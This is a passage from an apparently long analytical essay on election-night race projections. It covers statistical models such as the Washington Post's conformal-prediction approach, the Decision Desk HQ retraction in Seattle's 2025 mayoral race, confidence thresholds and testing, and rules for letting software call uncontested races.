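American networks have used statistical forecasts of this kind since the 1950s. *Bayesian Models and Methods in Public Policy and Government Settings* (2011) describes how CBS used an early computer, the UNIVAC, and a regression-style model by the statistician Max Woodbury to predict the 1952 presidential election. NBC's parent company hired a consulting firm in 1960 to develop a fast projection method, and from 1962 the statistician John Tukey led a team that analysed results for NBC as they arrived. The team's main difficulty was estimating state results from a few early returns.

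A desk can avoid part of the problem by picking precincts at random before the election and sending someone to collect each result. The order in which counties publish then matters much less. CBS News lists sample precincts among its inputs. Its models compare these with past votes and registration by region, and it makes a projection only when the models and its experts agree.

Warren Mitofsky and Murray Edelman, two of the people most closely associated with election-night estimation, described its methods to other statisticians in the Washington Statistical Society's 2001 Hansen Lecture. The *Journal of Official Statistics* published the lecture in 2002 as "Election Night Estimation". Edelman worked at the Voter News Service, which had supplied the networks with faulty data in 2000.

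The Washington Post has published more about its live model than any other American news organisation has about a comparable one. The Post built the model to inform readers, and Jeremy Bowers, then the paper's director of engineering, says in Axios' *The Washington Post won't predict the election outcome* (2020) that it "is not designed to call races or predict outcomes". Even so, the model's record is the best public evidence on how accurately software can estimate the votes still to be counted.

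The first version ran during Virginia's 2019 legislative elections and estimated only turnout. It predicted each precinct's turnout from earlier elections and demographics, then adjusted the remaining predictions as precincts reported. Bronner and colleagues found that the forecast of total turnout for the House of Delegates was 10.3% too low before any results, 3.2% too low with a quarter of precincts in and 0.7% too low with three-quarters in. For the state Senate, the forecast improved until the halfway point and then overshot. With 92% of precincts in, it was 4.3%, or about 92,000 votes, too high, an overestimate that would only delay a call.

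The model's estimates of the whole election improved much more than its predictions for precincts that had not yet reported. Across all House precincts, the average error fell from 148 votes to four, mostly because reported precincts no longer needed predictions. In unreported precincts, it fell to about 90 by halfway and stayed there. In the Senate, that error was 151 votes at the end of the night, higher than at the start. The last places to report are often the hardest to predict, and a close race depends on them.

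Its ranges were also too narrow. Bronner and colleagues designed them to contain the true figure 95% of the time, but with three-quarters of precincts in, they contained it in only 86% of House precincts and 81% of Senate ones. The most likely explanation is that late-reporting urban precincts had unusually high turnout, which was not apparent from the earlier, more rural results.

### Quantile regression and conformal prediction

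For 2020 the Post replaced this method with one that makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the errors. It developed the model with Decision Desk HQ and its partner 0ptimus, according to The Washington Post's *2020-election-night-model* (2020). Lenny Bronner of the Post built it with John Cherian, then a doctoral student in statistics at Stanford. Stanford News' *Stanford statisticians and Washington Post data scientists build more honest prediction models* (2021) calls the model the first real-world use of a method that Emmanuel Candès, Yaniv Romano and Evan Patterson developed at Stanford.

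Quantile regression estimates a level that a chosen share of outcomes should fall below for counties with given characteristics, while ordinary regression estimates the average outcome. Fitting a quantile regression at 5% and again at 95% gives a range that should contain the outcomes of nine counties in ten.

Ranges fitted to one set of counties are often too narrow for others. Conformal prediction corrects this by testing the ranges on counted counties that the regression did not use. If the range for one such county runs from 40,000 to 50,000 votes and the true figure is 52,000, its score is 2,000, because the figure is 2,000 votes outside the range. If the true figure is 45,000, the score is −5,000, because the figure is 5,000 votes inside the nearer end. The program finds the score that about 90% of the test counties do not exceed and moves both ends of every range outwards by that amount,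 or inwards if it is negative.

This method is attractive because its adjusted ranges are mathematically guaranteed to contain the true result at least 90% of the time, however poor the regression is, provided the counted and uncounted counties are exchangeable. In practice, this means that the order in which counties report must be unrelated to their results, which is almost never true on election night.

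According to Stanford News, Cherian and Bronner dealt with this by measuring the change since 2016 in fully counted areas and assuming that similar counties would change equally. They tested the model on every presidential election from 1992 on and found that its predictions closely matched the results. In 2020 it favoured Biden in Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania for days while the count continued, and he won all three.

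*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) tested how ignoring reporting order affects the core of the Post's method, using about 3,000 counties arranged by time zone from east to west. Ranges meant to cover 90% of results covered well under that share whenever the count reached a new time zone. The paper's remedy is to adjust, after each county, the error rate used to set the next range. With a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers that rate by 0.9 percentage points, which widens the range, and a success raises the rate by 0.1 points. With these adjustments, coverage stayed near 90% throughout.

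This repair is less useful for race calls than it sounds. It needs results to arrive one county at a time, but real counts often arrive in large batches. It also widens the ranges only after some have missed, and it controls only how often they miss on average over many counties. A desk makes one call in a race and may make it before a miss has widened the ranges. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) takes a different approach to the same county data. It gives counted counties unequal weights, so that those most like the uncounted ones can have more influence. How well this works depends on how well someone judges which counties are alike.

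The Post has since revised its model. In *Election modeling in 2024*, Cherian, Bronner and Candès described the previous version as unstable and noted that the pattern of errors changes from one election to the next. The new version makes two forecasts of the margin in each county. One uses the county's previous margin, racial make-up and education levels, and estimates the shift from that previous margin using fully counted counties. The other starts from the county's partial count and adjusts it for how margins in that state usually change as the last votes come in.

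The model combines the two forecasts according to how reliable each has been. If the first has a typical error of four points and the second of two, their variances are 16 and 4, so the second gets 80% of the weight. To estimate the statewide range, the program re-creates the night's data many times with errors drawn from those it has observed, refits the model each time and records how much the statewide margin moves. This method still assumes that the remaining errors in different counties are independent. If the model misses in the same direction in every late county, the statewide range will be too narrow.

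The Washington Post's *elex-live-model* includes two features that automated calls would need. Staff can list states where they want to override the model's call. They can also check how wrong the model would have been in an earlier election if only the counties that have reported so far had been counted. If the model would have picked the wrong winner from those counties four years ago, that is a good reason to delay an automated call.

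Much less is public about the New York Times's live model, whose display many readers know as "the needle". The Alan Turing Institute's *Modelling Mail-In Votes In the 2020 US Election* (2021) reports that the Times's figures for remaining votes in 2020 relied on turnout estimates from Edison Research. On election night in 2024, the neuroscientist and election analyst Sam Wang praised the model's technical quality in *Geek's Guide to the Election 2024* (Wang, 2024). His praise is some evidence that the model is good, but it can't replace a record of errors, which Bronner and colleagues noted that news organisations usually don't publish.

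### A test in Brazil

Brazil's 2026 runoff is the most detailed recent test of live projections. The website Arvor published its code before the polls closed, then issued a projection every five minutes. It compared each municipality's runoff count with its first-round count at the same stage. When 1.6% of sections had been counted, it projected 52.8% for Lula, with a 90% range of 51.2% to 54.3%. Lula's final share was 51.79%, which was within the range of all 53 projections issued that night.

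Those 53 successes are not independent, because all the projections concern one election and share one baseline. If the first was sound, the rest probably would be too. The baseline was also unusually good, because the same two candidates had faced the same voters three weeks earlier.

Coelho built a second projection from section-level records and set its uncertainty from errors in the 2022 runoff. Its 90% range should have excluded the final margin about 10% of the time, but did so in 43% of the minutes tested. Using errors from the 2018 runoff instead would have made the projection look several times less certain, because errors in the first half of that count were four to eight times as large as in 2022. The two finalists in 2018 had won only 75% of the first-round vote, compared with 92% in 2022 and 2026, so the first round was a weaker guide to the second.

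Most published tests use 90% or 95% ranges, while NBC accepts one error in 200. A model can pass a test at 90% and still be badly wrong about the rare misses that cause wrong calls.

### What voter surveys add

A voter survey is most useful when the count provides the least information. It gives a first estimate of the shift before any place has reported. It can also show how different kinds of voters are splitting, which helps because county data often don't separate mail ballots from in-person ones. CBS, for instance, polls absentee and early voters by telephone and interviews people at polling places.

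AP VoteCast interviewed 133,103 registered voters between 26 October and 3 November 2020 and produced estimates for the presidential race in all 50 states, according to AP-NORC's *APVoteCast2020 Public Report* (2021). That averages about 2,660 people a state. Even if they were a perfect random sample and all voted, the estimated margin between two candidates could be off by nearly four points in either direction.

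An error of that size hardly matters in Alabama. Donald Trump won the state by 28 points in 2016, and AP called it for him in 2020 based partly on VoteCast, as MPR News' *Election 2020* (2020) reported. In a close race, the same survey can't show who won. AP says VoteCast is never the only factor in a call, and WHYY quotes AP's promise never to declare a winner in a competitive contest before enough votes are counted.

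Surveys have errors that larger samples don't fix. The National Press Foundation warns that early exit-poll figures cover only people who voted early in the day. In 2004, exit polls overstated support for John Kerry (Edison/Mitofsky 2005). Software should therefore give a survey less weight as votes arrive, and treat a large gap between the survey and the count as a reason to hold the call.

### Seattle's mayoral race, 2025

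On 4 November 2025, Seattle's mayor, Bruce Harrell, ran for re-election against Katie Wilson, a progressive activist. Washington votes by mail and accepts ballots postmarked by Election Day, so counting continues for days. Harrell led by 8,319 votes on election night, with 118,043 ballots counted (Westside Seattle, 2025). His lead grew to 11,183 the next day (The Urbanist, 2025).

On 6 November Decision Desk HQ projected that Harrell would win the Seattle mayor's race. It withdrew the projection the next day. Scott Tranter, its director of data science, said King County Elections had told the firm that about 71,000 Seattle ballots remained, when the true number was about 100,000. Halei Watkins, the county's communications manager, denied this. She told KUOW that she and a colleague handled all media questions, that neither had given out the 71,000 figure, and that they had consistently said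 about 100,000. Both statements appear in KUOW's *Decision Desk HQ retracts call projecting Harrell's victory in Seattle mayor's race* (2025).

The published figures suggest that Decision Desk HQ may instead have calculated the 71,000 from its own turnout forecast, directly or by mistake. The firm also told KUOW that it had expected voters to return just over 250,000 ballots, but they returned 279,044. With 100,000 of those outstanding at the time of the call, about 179,000 had been counted, and 250,000 minus 179,000 is 71,000. This inference rests on round figures and doesn't prove that the county never supplied the number, but it fits the county's denial.

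Harrell's exact lead when the firm made the call is less clear. He led by 11,183 votes on 5 November and by 4,300 after the count on 7 November, when The Seattle Medium's *Harrell Clings To Narrow Lead In Seattle Mayor's Race* (2025) gave the totals as 116,435 to 112,135. The Urbanist says that Wilson gained steadily after 5 November, so L was between 4,300 and 11,183.

| Outstanding ballots (R) | Needed share if L was 11,183 | Needed share if L was 4,300 |
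|---|---|---|
| 71,000, Decision Desk HQ's figure at the call | 57.9% | 53.0% |
| 100,000, King County's figure | 55.6% | 52.2% |
| 103,000, Decision Desk HQ's figure at the retraction | 55.4% | 52.1% |

The lead was probably near the top of that range. Officials added about 54,000 ballots to the count on 7 November. If those ballots split as the next batch did, Harrell was ahead by a little over 10,000 votes before that.

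In that next batch, on 10 November, Wilson gained 21,334 votes (about 56%) and Harrell 16,943, according to West Seattle Blog's *Wilson takes a sliver of a lead in Seattle mayor's race* (2025). If Harrell's lead L was 11,183 and the remaining ballots all split that way, he would have won by about 3,000 votes with 71,000 outstanding. With 100,000 outstanding, Wilson would have won by about 300, so the wrong figure for R was enough to change the projected winner.

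It does not fully excuse the call. Even with 71,000 ballots left, Wilson needed at most 57.9% of them, only two points more than she went on to win. Decision Desk HQ couldn't have known her later share, and it may have been reassured by the 5 November batch, which favoured Harrell. But Wilson had beaten him by nearly ten points in the August primary, and late ballots in Seattle have historically leaned left (Johnson, 2025, *Seattle Mayor Bruce Harrell concedes reelection fight to progressive activist Katie Wilson*, AP). KUOW's news director, Jason Pagano, cited the late trend and the 100,000 uncounted ballots to explain why the station had not followed the call.

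Software can catch a bad estimate of uncounted ballots by subtracting the ballots counted from the ballots received, which King County publishes, and comparing the result with the figure the desk is using. The Seattle Medium mistakenly subtracted from the number of registered voters and wrote that more than 270,000 ballots were potentially uncounted after 7 November. Based on returned ballots, the figure was closer to 49,000. With the larger figure, Wilson would have seemed to need 50.8% of the remaining ballots instead of 54.4%. That makes the race look more open than it was, but it wouldn't have led anyone to call it too soon.

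After the 10 November count, Wilson led by 91 votes, with about 14,000 received ballots uncounted. Harrell now needed just over 50.3% of them, which the pattern of late ballots made unlikely but not impossible. By 12 November Wilson's lead was 1,976, and election officials estimated that no more than 1,320 ballots remained. Harrell would have needed about 125% of them. Decision Desk HQ called the race again that day, this time for Wilson, as did nearly all the local news outlets.

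## Choosing how sure to be and testing whether the software is

Decision Desk HQ says it must be more than 99.9999% confident before it projects a winner, but it still projected the wrong one in Seattle. A strict confidence threshold is useful only if the desk's estimate of the probability is accurate. Before a desk lets software make calls, it has to decide how much risk to accept and then test whether the software estimates that risk correctly.

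### Weighing an error against a delay

Suppose a wrong call does harm W, waiting does harm D in the same units, and p is the chance that the leader will lose. Calling now has an expected cost of pW, while waiting until the result is beyond doubt costs D. Calling is cheaper when

pW < D, or p < D / W

The confidence threshold depends on how much more harmful a wrong call is than waiting. If a wrong call is 1,000 times as harmful, the desk should accept a risk of no more than one in 1,000.

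In the imagined governor's race at midnight, a standard error of five points in the forecast gave the Republican about one chance in 180 of winning. With W at 1,000 times D, calling the race would have an expected loss of 5.6D, compared with D for waiting, so the desk should wait. With a standard error of three points, the Republican's chance falls to about one in 80,000 and the expected loss from a call to about an eightieth of D, so the desk should call the race. The decision changes at about 4.1 points. A desk that believed its standard error was four points when it was really five would therefore call the race when it should wait.

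D has to cover the whole wait, so it is tiny when a county's results will settle the race in ten minutes, and the threshold should then be very strict. If the next ballots are a week away, D is larger and the desk can justify a little more risk.

### Chow's rule

Designers of pattern recognition systems face the same choice, because a program that can't identify something may do better to decline than to guess. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the best rule for declining. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) state the rule in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* as picking the answer with the lowest expected loss, and declining if that loss is higher than the loss from declining. With two possible answers, a loss of 1 for a mistake and a loss of c for declining, the program answers only when its chance of being right exceeds 1 − c. For a two-candidate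 race, c is D/W, and declining means leaving the race uncalled.

The program doesn't need an exact probability, only whether it is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if c is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer. With an error threshold of one in 1,000, software that confuses a risk of one in 80,000 with one in a million does no harm, but confusing one in 180 with one in 2,000 does, because those risks fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

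AP VoteCast's 2024 record illustrates how declining to call close races can prevent errors. AP-NORC's *Assessing AP VoteCast 2024* (2025) reports that at 5 p.m. on Election Day the survey had the right winner in 96% of presidential, Senate and governor's contests, including 47 of the 50 states for president. An error rate of 4% is far too high for race calls. But every miss was within the margin of sampling error, so a rule against calling races inside that margin would have prevented all the mistakes. It would also have left some contests uncalled in which the survey was right.

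A desk may be unable to measure public confusion and a few hours' delay in the same units. Franc and colleagues describe an alternative, setting a maximum error rate among the answers and then answering as often as possible. They proved that this leads to the same kind of strategy, with a single cut-off for risk. The cut-off can be higher than the maximum error rate because most answers carry much less risk than the riskiest one. If 4,000 calls each had a one in 100,000 chance of error and another 1,000 each had a one in 200 chance, the desk would expect about five wrong calls, an error rate of 0.1% with a cut-off of 0.5%.

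All of this assumes that the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. In an election the classes are the candidates. A news organisation could hardly defend requiring more certainty to call a race for a Democrat than for a Republican, so it would do better to correct the probabilities.

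A probability may also leave out the doubt that comes from an unfamiliar case. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where the available data don't settle the answer, from novelty, where a case is unlike anything in the model's training data. A close race is ambiguous, while novel cases include a state that has just changed how it handles mail ballots and a county whose totals are in the wrong columns. Many common models learn only how inputs relate to outcomes, so they can't detect unfamiliar inputs and may give 99.99% for a race unlike any they were trained on. The paper describes a separate filter that screens each case before it reaches the model. The checks and holds on the count feed could serve as part of such a filter.

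### Who bears the costs

The desk that sets the threshold bears only part of the harm from a wrong call or a late one. After the networks declared George W. Bush president-elect in the early hours of 8 November 2000, Al Gore phoned Bush to concede, then took it back moments before he was due to concede publicly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Studies Blame TV Networks for Election ‘Debacle’*. Bush eventually won, so the call did great damage even though it named the right person. A cautious desk would therefore define p as the chance of having to retract the call, which is higher than the chance that the leader will lose.

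Waiting can harm the public too. Before the 2026 midterms, CBS News' *Why some 2026 races won't be decided on election night* (2026) warned that some candidates might treat slow calls as evidence of fraud. For the news organisation, the main loss may be the chance to be first. Decision Desk HQ's *Election Night 2024 By The Numbers* (2024) advertises that the firm was first to project the winner in three straight presidential elections. It called the 2024 race at 1:22 a.m., and the Associated Press, according to its own records, called it at 5:34 a.m. Both were right, but one correct early call is very weak evidence that the earlier caller's threshold was sensible. If a desk counts the benefit of being first in D, and only its own embarrassment in W, it will take more risk than the public would want.

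Even a correct call can do harm if people elsewhere are still voting. Congress held more than a dozen hearings on this problem in the 1980s, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Election Night Coverage by the Networks* (2001). No confidence threshold can address this harm, because the harm doesn't depend on the chance of error.

W varies with what the race decides. Joe Lenski, who co-founded the polling firm Edison Research, told Poynter (2024) that CBS mistakenly called a couple of states for Michael Dukakis in 1988, "but it was no big deal", because Dukakis lost in a landslide. In 2020, Fox News' early call of Arizona for Joe Biden drew loud protests, although Biden won the state.

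A wrong call for a legislative seat usually reaches fewer people and is easier for the desk to correct, so W is smaller than for the presidency. D is smaller too, because fewer people are waiting for the result, and the threshold depends only on the ratio of D to W. For example, a legislative seat might have W at 1,000 and D at 1, while the presidency has W at 10 million and D at 1,000. The thresholds would be one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, a tenfold difference, even though W differs by a factor of 10,000. A legislative seat that decides control of a chamber needs a stricter threshold, and software can't apply one unless somebody has told it what depends on the seat.

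When the choice is between an automated call and a recommended one, D is the harm from waiting for a person to approve the call. The wait may be a minute in a Senate race that several analysts are already watching, but a recommended call for a legislative seat could stay in a queue for hours on a busy night. That delay is a better argument for automating minor calls than the idea that errors in them don't matter.

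### Error rates at scale

NBC required 99.5% confidence in 2022, according to NBC Chicago's *How the NBC News Decision Desk Calls Races on Midterm Election Night* (2022). ABC News' *How Projections Are Made* gives the same figure for ABC. David Chalian, CNN's political director, said his desk's standard was 99.9% in 2022, according to Ballotpedia's *How do major media outlets declare winners?* (2024).

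| Confidence required | Desk | W / D implied by the rule | Wrong calls in 5,000 if every call were at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | NBC, ABC | 200 | 25 |
| 99.9% | CNN | 1,000 | 5 |
| 99.9999% | Decision Desk HQ | 1,000,000 | 0.005 |

AP doesn't fit in this table because its standard of being right "100% of the time" (Meir, *How does AP call races?*, 2024) is an aim rather than a threshold.

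An error rate of 0.5% might be tolerable for a network that projects a few hundred races, but over 5,000 calls it means 25 wrong winners in one night. To have a 95% chance of no wrong calls among 5,000, the average risk per call would have to be about one in 100,000, assuming that errors were independent. If 0.5% is the most risk allowed on any call, a well-calibrated model should average at most 25 errors, because many races are much safer than that limit when a desk calls them. Software that checks every update would call some races sooner than a busy person would, so its average risk could be closer to the same limit.

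ABC also has a rule that doesn't depend on its models. It won't project a race when the margin is under one percentage point, even with every precinct reporting, because ballots may be outstanding and the unofficial county figures may contain errors. White reported in 2014 that AP had a similar rule and never called a race close enough to require a recount, though AP now sometimes does. A fixed margin rule is crude, but it protects against problems that the model's probability doesn't account for.

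### What AP's 99.9% means

The Associated Press reports that in 2024 it correctly called every race for president, governor, Senate and House, and was 99.9% accurate overall. That record is impressive, but the overall percentage depends heavily on which races it includes.

AP expected to declare winners in about 4,500 contested races and nearly 2,000 uncontested ones that November. If the 99.9% figure covers all 6,500, it implies six or seven wrong calls, or four to nine allowing for rounding. Practically all of them must have been in contested races, where the error rate would be about 0.14% instead of 0.1%. PBS News' *How the AP is able to declare winners in states* explains that many of AP's calls at poll closing are in uncontested races, which a program could get right from a list of candidates alone.

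AP has reported the same accuracy rate for different sets of races. White reports that AP was 99.9% accurate in 4,653 contested races in 2012, which implies between three and six wrong calls. AP gave 99.9% again for 2020, when it declared winners in more than 7,000 races. WBUR (2024) carried AP's figure of more than 5,000 contested races for that year. The 2012 rate is harder to achieve because it covers only contested races.

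Lopsided races lower the overall error rate even more. If all six or seven errors in 2024 were in 300 close races (a guess for illustration), AP's error rate in those races was about 2%. A program that called only uncontested and lopsided races could have a lower overall error rate than AP even if it were much worse at calling close ones. A fair comparison would measure the accuracy and speed of software and people on the same races.

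### Checking the same race again and again

A desk doesn't assess a race just once. Suppose software runs a test after each of 20 updates, and each test has a 0.5% chance of producing a wrong call. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one wrong call is

1 − 0.995^20 = 9.5%

The combined risk of 9.5% is 19 times the 0.5% risk of a single test, but it assumes that each update is a completely new sample. The 12th update actually contains nearly all the votes in the 11th, so if the 11th didn't produce a wrong call, the 12th probably won't either. If the 20 tests behaved like four independent ones, the total risk would be 2%. The real total is somewhere between 0.5% and 9.5%, and a desk can only find out where by replaying complete election nights.

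A well-calibrated probability doesn't accumulate risk in this way. Calibration means that events given a 99.5% probability happen 99.5% of the time. Suppose software calls each race when the leader's probability of winning first reaches 99.5%, and this probability correctly reflects all the votes counted so far. About 50 of every 10,000 calls made at that level will be wrong, whether the software checked each race once or 1,000 times. The earlier checks add no risk because the latest probability already accounts for everything they revealed.

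In the repeated test, 0.5% is the chance that random variation causes an error at each check, so more checks bring more chances of error. In the calibrated model, 0.5% is the chance that this leader will lose, given everything that has happened so far.

However, frequent checking can make a poorly calibrated model much more dangerous. Software that calls a race the first time p falls below the threshold may do so just after a clerk has inflated the lead by typing an extra zero. A desk could require p to stay below the threshold through several updates, including one from another source. AP already alerts its analysts whenever a new candidate takes the lead, so they can check whether the change is legitimate. An alert when p first falls below the threshold would be just as useful.

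### Calibration where it matters

The simplest way to check a model's calibration is to collect the cases where it gave a leader a probability of winning near 80%, count how many of those leaders won, and repeat this at other probabilities. The New York Times' needle gives live probabilities well before a race is settled (Poynter, 2024). Anyone who saved its figures, or those from Decision Desk HQ's Election Pulse, could check them this way.

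But a model's success at 80% confidence is weak evidence that it will succeed at 99.9%. The political scientist Gary King and co-authors found that in 1958 alone, 12 of 435 House races had outcomes to which an older model of congressional elections gave odds of one in 10,000 or less, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Researchers come up with a better way to forecast election results* (2023). If the model had been accurate, such an outcome would have happened at most about once in 23 elections of that size. With King's replacement model, it happened only once in the whole data set. Neither was a model of live vote counts, but live models often make similar assumptions about extreme errors.

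Calibration can also be good on average over the long run but poor for an hour. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, the replay of county results by time zone, measured how often its ranges were right over the latest 300 counties. A desk should check calibration by stage of the night as well as by state and type of race, because it will use the probabilities when new kinds of places start to report.

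Decision Desk HQ's threshold of one in a million is hard to reconcile with its record. The firm has withdrawn at least two wrong calls, for David Valadao in 2018 and Bruce Harrell in 2025. If it had made 100,000 calls, each with a one in a million chance of error, the probability of two or more wrong calls would be about one in 200. The 100,000 is a guess, and the firm may have used another threshold in 2018. Still, its stated confidence most likely covers errors in the model but not in its inputs, such as the estimate of 71,000 outstanding ballots in Seattle.

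The total risk of a wrong call is roughly the model's own risk plus the risk from bad data. If bad data cause a wrong call once in 10,000 races, cutting the model's error rate from one in 100,000 to one in a million lowers the total only slightly. Better checks on the count would lower it much more.

### Replays, silent running and corrupted data

A desk can test software without publishing anything. In a replay, the software receives an old election's votes in the order they arrived, including the mistakes and the turnout estimates of the time. Using the final, corrected totals would make the test too easy. A replay of Wisconsin's 2011 Supreme Court election, for example, should omit Brookfield's votes from Waukesha County's total, as the county's election-night report did.

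The software must also use no information about later events. The forecasting site FiftyPlusOne tested its 2026 pre-election model on every federal election from 2012 to 2024, using only the data available at each point. Its developer was satisfied with the results but said a few more months of tinkering might improve them. Such tinkering is a risk in any replay, because if developers keep adjusting a model until it handles seven known elections well, those elections no longer test it. A desk should therefore set aside some nights that the developers never see.

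The split between counted and uncounted places should also be realistic, because a random split would hide the effect of reporting order. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* tests its method on the 2020 election by training on 1,119 counties and predicting the other 1,957.

A replay should score the whole calling rule, including its decisions to hold off on a call. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a curve that plots a program's accuracy against the share of cases it declines. For race calls, the curve would show how many wrong calls the desk avoids by leaving more races to people. If two programs make no wrong calls, one that calls 90% of races by midnight is better than one that calls 40%.

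In silent running, software runs during a live election alongside human callers and records the calls it would have made. The Washington Post came close to this when it used its model internally before the 2020 general election, according to Axios. A silent run should record the time of each call, the probability, the data behind it and any hold. The software shouldn't have access to anyone else's calls, or it could score well by copying them. The desk should score the software against certified results rather than the human callers' decisions, because people working from the same count may have made the same mistake. Races that the software called and people declined to call should get the closest review, even if the software turned out to be right.

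Serious data faults are rare on ordinary election nights, so a desk also needs to rehearse with corrupted data. Hendrickx and colleagues note that test data must include the kinds of cases a program should decline. For race calls, these would include swapped candidates, missing towns, frozen feeds and false estimates of the outstanding vote. Software passes the rehearsal if it withholds the call and tells someone why. The Los Angeles Times' *TV’s Election Night Errors Still Ignite Partisan Rancor* reports that the networks called Florida for Bush in 2000 using figures that wrongly showed too few votes outstanding for Gore to catch up. Sheldon Gawiser, NBC's director of elections, said that both of that night's Florida calls "looked pretty solid" at the time (Los Angeles Times' *TV News Badly Embarrassed by Bad Calls*).

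The desk can also measure how large an error each call could withstand. In the governor's race, if the Republican won 54% of the outstanding vote, as forecast, he or she would need more than 625,000 ballots to overcome the Democrat's lead. That is over four times the estimated 150,000, so the call could withstand a very large error in the estimate. In Seattle, if Harrell led by 11,183 and the remaining ballots split like the next batch, Katie Wilson would have needed about 97,500 ballots to win, only 37% more than the 71,000 Decision Desk HQ was using.

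Rehearsals take time, which election projects often lack. The Voter News Service rebuilt its system after 2000, and the new one failed on election night in 2002. "There wasn't enough testing," a network analyst told Baseline, a technology magazine. The people who call races for AP complete extensive training sessions every election year, according to WBUR, so AP could include software in those sessions.

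### How many clean calls are enough

Suppose software makes n independent calls and gets them all right. If its true error rate is e, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − e)^n, or approximately exp(−en). This falls to 5% when en is about 3, so the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record is

e ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support an error rate of one in 1,000, a desk needs 3,000 calls with no errors. NBC's rate of one in 200 requires 600 such calls. Decision Desk HQ's rate of one in a million requires three million, which would take 100 Novembers even if the firm called 30,000 elections in each. A single error raises the requirement by more than half, so a desk aiming for one in 1,000 would need about 4,700 calls instead of 3,000.

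AP made no errors at the top of the ballot in 2024, in roughly 535 contests, counting each state's presidential vote separately. By the rule of three, that record is consistent with an error rate as high as 0.56%, slightly above NBC's limit. AP (2024) reports a perfect record for the same offices in 2020. Adding those contests would lower the upper bound to about 0.28%, but choosing two years without errors leaves out the Valadao call in 2018.

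The Voter News Service had a reassuring record before 2000 too. Its director, Ted Savaglio, told Congress that its methods had been wrong only once before in nearly 900 contests since 1990 (WSWS, 2001). Shepard, writing in the *American Journalism Review*, also counted one wrong projection of a major race in ten years. One error in 900 independent calls is consistent with a true error rate of up to 0.53%, so the record couldn't show that the system was safe enough for a presidential election that depended on one state.

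The test calls also have to resemble the calls that the software will make. Three thousand correct calls in uncontested races would not show how reliably the software calls contested ones. A desk should count only races in which the software had to use its estimate, and score those near the threshold separately.

### Why one night is not 5,000 tests

The rule of three assumes that calls are independent, but races on the same night share voters, survey methods, software and often a count feed, so a single error can affect hundreds of calls.

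The 2000 exit polls are a clear example. Billy Tauzin, who chaired the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, said its staff had found that the Voter News Service overestimated Gore's vote in 34 states and underestimated it in 15. If the states' errors had been independent and equally likely to go either way, a split that uneven would happen in about one election in 100.

Polls in different states erred in the same direction again in 2026. Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, compared final polling averages with AP's results the following afternoon, while some states were still counting. The averages understated Democrats in several important contests, in some cases by more than nine points, and had the wrong leader in the Texas governor's race and South Carolina's Senate race. A live model that began the night with those averages would have started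 with errors in the same direction in all these states. Counted votes would gradually correct the errors, but a call at poll closing might come too early for that.

Survey statisticians have a formula for the effect of such shared errors. If every pair of calls has a correlation of r, then n calls provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. Suppose the usual chance of a wrong call is 0.1%, but one wrong call raises the chance that any other is wrong to 1.1%. That is a correlation of about 0.01. It sounds small, yet it reduces 5,000 calls to the equivalent of 98, and no number of additional races on the same night could bring the total above 100. A clean night would then support an error rate of only about 3%. The real correlation is unknown and is probably higher among similar races in one state than between distant ones.

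Under these assumptions, a desk would need about 30 general election nights without a wrong call to support a claimed error rate of one in 1,000. Since these nights come only every two years, most would have to be replays of past elections, and the older ones predate the growth of mail voting.

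## Sorting races into those software may call and those it may not

A handful of election nights can't show that software is safe for every kind of race. A desk can still limit the software to races where the evidence for the winner is unusually strong. No large American desk has published a procedure for doing this, but AP's rules and Akashic's supply most of the parts. A workable version would apply these tests in order:

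1. If a ballot check confirms that a race is uncontested, the software calls it at the legal poll-closing time.
2. If the count feed has a hold that affects the race, the software waits.
3. If the race meets any condition on a fixed list of exclusions, it goes to a person, whatever the margin.
4. If past results, a voter survey or first returns, and a verified count all point to the same winner by a large margin, the software may call the race.
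5. Every other race goes to a person.

The exclusions come before the margin so that a big lead can't override them.

### Uncontested races

The Associated Press (AP) has called uncontested races in bulk for at least a decade. According to its *AP Elections API 2.1 Developer's Guide* (2016), AP calls them all when polls close, waiting for the second closing in a state with two time zones. The guide doesn't specify whether a person starts the batch. But with nearly 2,000 uncontested races in 2024, a person who spent 30 seconds approving each one would have needed almost 17 hours. Ballotpedia also exempts these races from its usual criteria, according to *How we decide when to call an election*, and marks an unopposed candidate as the projected winner after the election.

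A call in an uncontested race doesn't depend on the vote count, but it can be wrong if the candidate list is faulty. If a desk's database omits one of two candidates, the software will treat the race as uncontested and call it. The ballot check should therefore compare the database with the official candidate list shortly before Election Day, and with a sample ballot where the county publishes one.

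The check for whether a race is contested has to compare the number of candidates with the number of seats. If four candidates run for three seats, the race is contested because any of the four could lose. The program should then use the margin between third and fourth place rather than the margin between first and second.

Write-in candidates are a harder problem because their names aren't on the ballot. Lisa Murkowski won Alaska's 2010 Senate election as a write-in after losing the Republican primary. Many states count write-in votes only for candidates who have registered, so the software can treat a race with a registered write-in as contested. In states without that requirement, a desk could rely on its reporters to flag any serious write-in campaign.

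A candidate who withdraws or dies after the ballot-printing deadline may still win votes, and state law determines whether those votes count. Mel Carnahan died three weeks before the 2000 election and still won Missouri's Senate race. Software could have named the candidate with the most votes, but readers also needed to know who would take the seat. A person should call any race with a late withdrawal or death, even if only one living candidate remains.

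The software should use a poll closing time that staff can change during the evening, because a judge may order some polling places to stay open late. A program that reads only the published timetable would then call races while people are still voting.

Some contested races also leave no doubt about which party will win. California's election system, for example, can put two Democrats against each other in November. AP counts such a seat towards the party's total before it has called the race, according to WBUR's *How the AP calls election winners*. Software could do the same using the party affiliations on the ballot, as long as it left the winner's name blank.

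### Contested races at poll closing

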